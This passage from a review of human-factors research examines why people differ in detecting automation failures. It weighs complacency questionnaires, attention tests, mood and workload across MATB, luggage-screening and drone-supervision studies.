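With one gauge, the over-trusting person and the person with the habit detect faults at the same rate and differ only in their gaze. As the panel grows, the over-trusting person's score falls, while the other two maintain theirs until they run out of time to look. Real people probably wouldn't fit these patterns so neatly, since someone could trust the automation too much and still make a few extra looks at a larger panel.

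The most direct evidence would be a count of how many missed faults people had looked at while the pointer was in the wrong place. If they had looked at most of them, a learned habit of not pressing is a more plausible cause, although an unclear display could produce the same result. Prompting people to look at one gauge, as described earlier, would show whether they can recognize the fault when they try. If people hadn't looked at most of the missed faults, a habit of not pressing can't be the main problem. The correlation of −0.57 between gaps and detection suggests that looking matters a good deal, but gaps account for only about a third of the variation in detection.

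A researcher could also change what people know without changing what they experience, by announcing halfway through a session that the automation will now miss half the faults, then recording gaze for the few minutes before the next failure. Over-trusting people and efficient people should both start looking more at once. People with a learned habit should go on as before until they have corrected several faults themselves.

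To separate over-trust from efficiency, the researcher has to pay people known amounts for tracking, fuel management and detecting gauge faults, and then calculate how often they should check the gauges. Doubling the payment for gauge faults should bring efficient people to the new best rate, while over-trusting people would remain below it. The researcher would first have to tell people the real failure rate or give them time to learn it, because otherwise someone who checks too seldom may only be misjudging how often the automation fails.

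Researchers could also test this by having people monitor four automated gauges for an hour, then adding a fifth of a different shape and telling them that the same automation handles it. If people have learned a separate habit for each gauge, they should respond well to faults on the new one, because they have not yet learned to neglect it. If they trust the automation as a whole, they should neglect the new gauge from the start. A new gauge attracts attention because it is new, so the test would also need a comparison group that monitors all five manually.

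## Why do some people detect more faults than others?

People differ widely in how many faults they catch, even with the same panel and the same instructions. In the 2023 dial study by Eisma and colleagues, 33 students watched the same videos and caught an average of 46.8% of crossings, with a standard deviation of 11.7 percentage points. If the scores followed a normal curve, about two-thirds of the students caught between 35% and 59%. Chance explains little of this variation, because each student saw roughly 450 crossings. If all the students had been equally good, chance would have produced a standard deviation of only about 2 points.

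The students also differed widely in how they divided their gaze among the dials. The slope of glance rate against bandwidth, which measures how strongly a student favoured the fast dials, averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.24. A student one standard deviation above the average looked at the fastest dial about 19 more times a minute than at the slowest, while a student one standard deviation below the average looked at it only about six more times.

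The students' detection rates probably differed partly because some students pressed the key more readily than others. They made an average of 0.117 false presses a second, with a standard deviation of 0.155, so a few students must have pressed far more often than the rest. Those students probably got credit by chance for some crossings they never saw.

### What the questionnaires and tests ask

Researchers have mostly looked for explanations in people's attitudes to automation and in their ability to pay attention. They have used the following measures.

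| Measure | What a person does | What it is meant to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency-Potential Rating Scale | Rates agreement with 20 statements about automated devices | Readiness to rely on automation |
| Revised complacency scale (2019) | Rates 10 statements about using and checking automation, many of them set in busy conditions | Readiness to leave automation unchecked |
| Cognitive Failures Questionnaire | Reports how often 25 everyday lapses happened in the past six months, such as missing a road sign | Absent-mindedness |
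| Boredom Proneness Scale | Answers yes or no to 28 statements, such as whether it is easy to concentrate | Tendency to get bored |
| Working-memory test | Keeps information in mind while using it | Capacity to handle several things at once |
| Sustained-attention test | Responds to occasional targets in a long, dull task | Ability to stay alert |

Only the tests of working memory and sustained attention measure what people can do. The questionnaires rely on self-reports, and an absent-minded person may not remember every lapse.

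Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale in the early 1990s with 139 students, and got similar results from another 175. One of its statements is about feeling safer paying money into a cash machine than handing it to a bank teller. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues' main criticism in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) is that the scale asks how much people trust particular devices, whereas complacency is mostly about what people neglect when they are busy. Some of the devices, such as video recorders and library card catalogues, are also outdated.

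Merritt and colleagues tested their replacement scale on 475 people online. Its ten statements fell into two groups, one about using automation to reduce workload and one about monitoring it. Scores on the workload statements correlated moderately with the older scale, but scores on the monitoring statements did not. The older scale may therefore miss the attitude most closely related to checking.

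To test whether the new scale predicted complacency, the researchers described situations with automation and a heavy workload, and asked people how often they would check the automation. People who favoured monitoring more strongly gave less complacent answers (a correlation of −0.42). This is weak evidence about real behaviour, because someone who has just said that monitoring matters is likely to say that they would do it.

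### Forty students and three questionnaires

Prinzel, DeVries, Freeman and Mikulka (2001) compared questionnaire scores with monitoring performance. Forty students did the MATB tracking and fuel tasks by hand while automation handled the gauges, in two 40-minute sessions a day apart. They also filled in the complacency, cognitive-failure and boredom questionnaires. The researchers split the students at the median complacency score. According to Gawron, the high-scoring group did worse at both monitoring and tracking.

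In the same year, DeVries submitted a master's thesis, *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*. DeVries used the same three questionnaires, along with ratings of workload and boredom, and reached almost the same conclusion. Freeman directed the thesis and Mikulka sat on the committee. The thesis and the 2001 report very probably describe one experiment, so they count here as one piece of evidence.

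*Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002) reports the results more fully. The automation's reliability was constant for some students and variable for others. Only high scorers in the constant-reliability group monitored poorly, and everyone else monitored about equally well. Prinzel measured monitoring with *A′*, which, like *d′*, accounts for false alarms, so the poor monitors were worse at telling faults from normal readings, not just more hesitant to press the key.

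Over-trust seems to be an incomplete explanation, because the high scorers also did worse at tracking. Their average tracking error was nearly twice that of the low scorers (30.15 against 15.98). If they had neglected the gauges because they trusted the automation, they should have had more attention left for tracking. They also rated their workload higher, at 57 against 47 on a 100-point scale. They seem to have been short of attention, since they did worse at two tasks and found the whole session harder.

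But a shortage of attention doesn't explain why high scorers monitored normally when reliability varied. Variable automation may have prompted them to keep checking, which may have worsened their tracking. Across the experiment, students with variable automation had a tracking error of 28.94, compared with 17.20 for those with constant automation. Earlier MATB experiments had found no measurable difference of this kind, so this result weakens the argument that people with constant automation were simply checking too little.

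### Why the questionnaires can't separate attention from attitude

Students who scored high on the complacency scale were also more prone to boredom, averaging 26 on the 28-item boredom scale, compared with 15 for low scorers. Scores on the three questionnaires were strongly correlated: 0.596 between complacency potential and boredom proneness, 0.709 between complacency potential and cognitive failures, and 0.717 between boredom proneness and cognitive failures. Based on these correlations, complacency and boredom scores together predict about 64% of the variation in cognitive-failure scores.

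Suppose, for example, that detection correlates −0.40 with complacency potential and −0.45 with cognitive failures, and that the two questionnaires correlate 0.709. Complacency potential would then correlate only −0.13 with detection among people with the same cognitive-failure score, while cognitive failures would still correlate −0.26 among people with the same complacency score. With 40 people, this difference would be weak evidence that attention matters more than attitude. Each of the original correlations has a standard error of about 0.13, so the −0.40 and the −0.45 could easily swap in a second sample, which would reverse the conclusion.

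A larger sample would make the estimates more precise, but it would not show what causes what. People who know they are absent-minded may sensibly rely on machines more. Prinzel similarly proposes that people who can't divide their attention among several tasks may resort to trusting the automation. If so, poor attention lowers detection partly by raising trust, and comparing people with equal trust would hide that part of its effect. A tendency to agree with questionnaire statements whatever their content could also raise all three scores. Researchers could learn more about the causes by testing attention directly and by changing people's trust, for instance by giving them different descriptions of the same automation.

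### How well does the complacency scale predict missed faults?

An earlier MATB experiment, reported in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, 1993), produced weaker results. In it, 24 non-pilots did the usual three tasks with automated gauges. Among people with high complacency scores, those who scored higher detected fewer failures (correlation −0.42). If half of the 24 counted as high scorers, the correlation comes from 12 people, and its true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.80 to +0.20.

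A much larger study, *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (Drzakowski, 2005), found no relationship between complacency potential and monitoring. In it, 253 students searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives with the help of an automatic detector that made mistakes. Among the 124 whose monitoring Drzakowski analysed, complacency potential had a correlation of 0.00 with how often they disagreed with the detector and −0.06 with how often they correctly overruled it. With that many people, a true correlation as strong as −0.42 would be very unlikely to produce a result so close to zero.

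Drzakowski suggested that the scale might be at fault. Its 12 items did not fall into the four groups that its developers had found, and people's answers were not very consistent: alpha, the usual index of consistency, was 0.60, below the conventional minimum of 0.70. Inconsistent answers weaken a correlation. Dividing the correlation by the square root of alpha roughly corrects for this, but only changes it from −0.06 to −0.08, so a poor scale can't account for the result.

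The same correction makes the overlap in the 2001 experiment look even larger. If the scale was as inconsistent there as in Drzakowski's study, its true correlation with cognitive failures would have been at least 0.92, and the two questionnaires would have measured almost the same thing. The scale's developers reported much better consistency, between 0.82 and 0.95 for its parts, which would put the true correlation nearer 0.75.

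Experience with the detector may explain why attitudes made so little difference. Students with high complacency scores trusted the detector more before the task but not after it. They learned after each bag whether they had been right, so they could soon judge the detector for themselves. In the MATB, a missed gauge resets without any feedback to the operator, so a mistaken attitude could last much longer. The luggage search was also the students' only task, and Drzakowski noted that complacency might appear only when people have several tasks, as earlier researchers had argued.

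### Working memory and the second failure

One failure is often followed by others. People can be slow to respond to a later failure because their attention stays on the first, as the Flight 401 crew's attention stayed on the faulty light. Researchers call this delay *cognitive lock-up*.

*Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, by Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center, examined whether some people react more slowly than others when one automation failure follows another. According to EHS Today's *Multi-Tasking and Working Memory* (2016), 85 students monitored displays resembling those of an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed first, and for some students an engine failed soon afterwards. Jipp had also given the students standard tests of working memory and sustained attention.

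The students responded more slowly to the second failure than to the first. Those with better working memory and sustained attention responded slightly faster to the first failure and had a larger advantage on the second. This is firmer evidence for the role of attention than a questionnaire can provide, because the tests measured ability directly. But the result concerns speed, so it doesn't show how many failures people with poorer scores would miss.

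### Lasting traits and passing moods

Personality has poorly predicted how well people monitor automation. Introverts and extraverts did about equally well in Singh's experiment, and in Drzakowski's study neither extraversion nor conscientiousness correlated above 0.04 with correctly overruling the detector. How people felt at the time may matter more. Among Singh's participants with constant automation, those who felt more energetic detected more failures at the start.

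In a two-hour simulation of drone work, mood again predicted accuracy and personality traits again did not. The 131 students supervised four drones and checked the automation's answers in two image tasks. They filled in a questionnaire on five broad personality traits beforehand, and one on their mood before and after. In the easier task, counting shapes, students who worried less were more accurate. In the harder task, telling enemy tanks from very similar friendly ones, distressed students were less accurate when the automation was right 60% of the time, but tended to be more accurate when it was right 87% of the time.

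The students rated their distress after the session, so poor performance may have caused the distress instead of resulting from it. Personality traits could still have some indirect influence, because students who scored high on neuroticism reported more distress and conscientious students reported less. But employers would have little reason to use a personality test to choose people for monitoring work. Jipp's results give more support to selecting or training people for working memory and sustained attention.

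### Do differences between people matter more in complex tasks?

The scanning formula from earlier suggests that a demanding panel separates good monitors from poor ones only up to a point. Suppose one person spends 80% of their time on the gauges and another spends 40%, with half-second looks and a ten-second limit.

| Number of gauges | 80% of time on gauges | 40% of time on gauges | Difference |
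|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 86% | 12 points |
| 8 | 86% | 63% | 23 points |
| 16 | 63% | 39% | 24 points |
| 32 | 39% | 22% | 17 points |
| 64 | 22% | 12% | 10 points |

A more attentive person and a less attentive one both find nearly every fault when there are few gauges, and both miss nearly every fault when there are very many. The difference between them is largest at intermediate numbers of gauges. A researcher who compared 4 gauges with 16 would therefore find that attention matters more as complexity rises, while one who compared 8 with 64 would find the opposite.

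The dial study shows a similar ambiguity in real data. When Eisma and colleagues blocked peripheral vision, average detection fell by about a third, and its standard deviation fell from 11.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The students became more alike in percentage points, but the spread was about a quarter of the average in both conditions.

Jipp's result is the most direct evidence that attention matters more when people have more to deal with, because the second failure occurred while they were still occupied with the first. But response times raise the same question of scale. Suppose a person with good working memory responds in 4 seconds to the first failure and 8 to the second, and a person with poorer working memory takes 5 and 10. The gap doubles from one second to two, although the slower person takes 25% longer both times.

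*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) found that the effect of *self-efficacy*, people's confidence that they can do a task well, reversed under high workload. People did the MATB tasks and could hand the tracking over to the computer. Confident people generally performed better and had lower complacency scores. Under high workload, however, they kept doing the tracking themselves, performed worse than less confident people and found the work harder. Their confidence apparently discouraged them from accepting the computer's help. This is an interaction between the person and the workload, although it concerns confidence and strategy more than attention.

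Comparisons between studies also suggest that differences in attention affect performance more when people have extra tasks. Prinzel describes a 1994 experiment in which Grubb and colleagues gave absent-minded people and others a simple vigilance task. Both groups performed equally well, but the absent-minded people reported a higher workload. They may have kept up by trying harder, which would leave them less capacity for a second task. This fits the 2001 experiment, where the high scorers tracked and monitored poorly and also tended to be absent-minded. Complacency potential was also related to monitoring in the MATB but not in the luggage search, where people had only one task. These experiments differed in many other ways, so the number of tasks is not the only plausible reason.

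Drzakowski's study allows a closer check because its X-ray images had three levels of difficulty. Students correctly overruled the detector less often on harder images, much as Bailey's participants missed more failures on harder displays. Students who reported more trust in the detector and liking for it after the task had used it more, and this relationship grew stronger as the images became harder. Trust rated before the task predicted use about equally well at every level of difficulty. Both findings concern whether students switched the detector on, not whether they caught its mistakes.

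Other experiments have had a suitable design. Bailey measured complacency potential and varied display difficulty with the same participants, but the main findings are separate effects of trust and difficulty. Lin (2017) developed a multi-drone simulation to study individual differences under different task configurations.

Sample size is a serious obstacle to finding such an interaction. Suppose a test of attention correlates 0.2 with detection in a simple task and 0.4 in a complex one, a substantial difference. To have an 80% chance of finding that difference with separate groups, a researcher would need about 325 people in each. The 1993 experiment had 24 people in total, the 2001 experiment had 40 and Jipp's had 85. Testing the same people in both tasks could reduce the number needed, but only if each person faced enough failures to measure their detection rate reliably.
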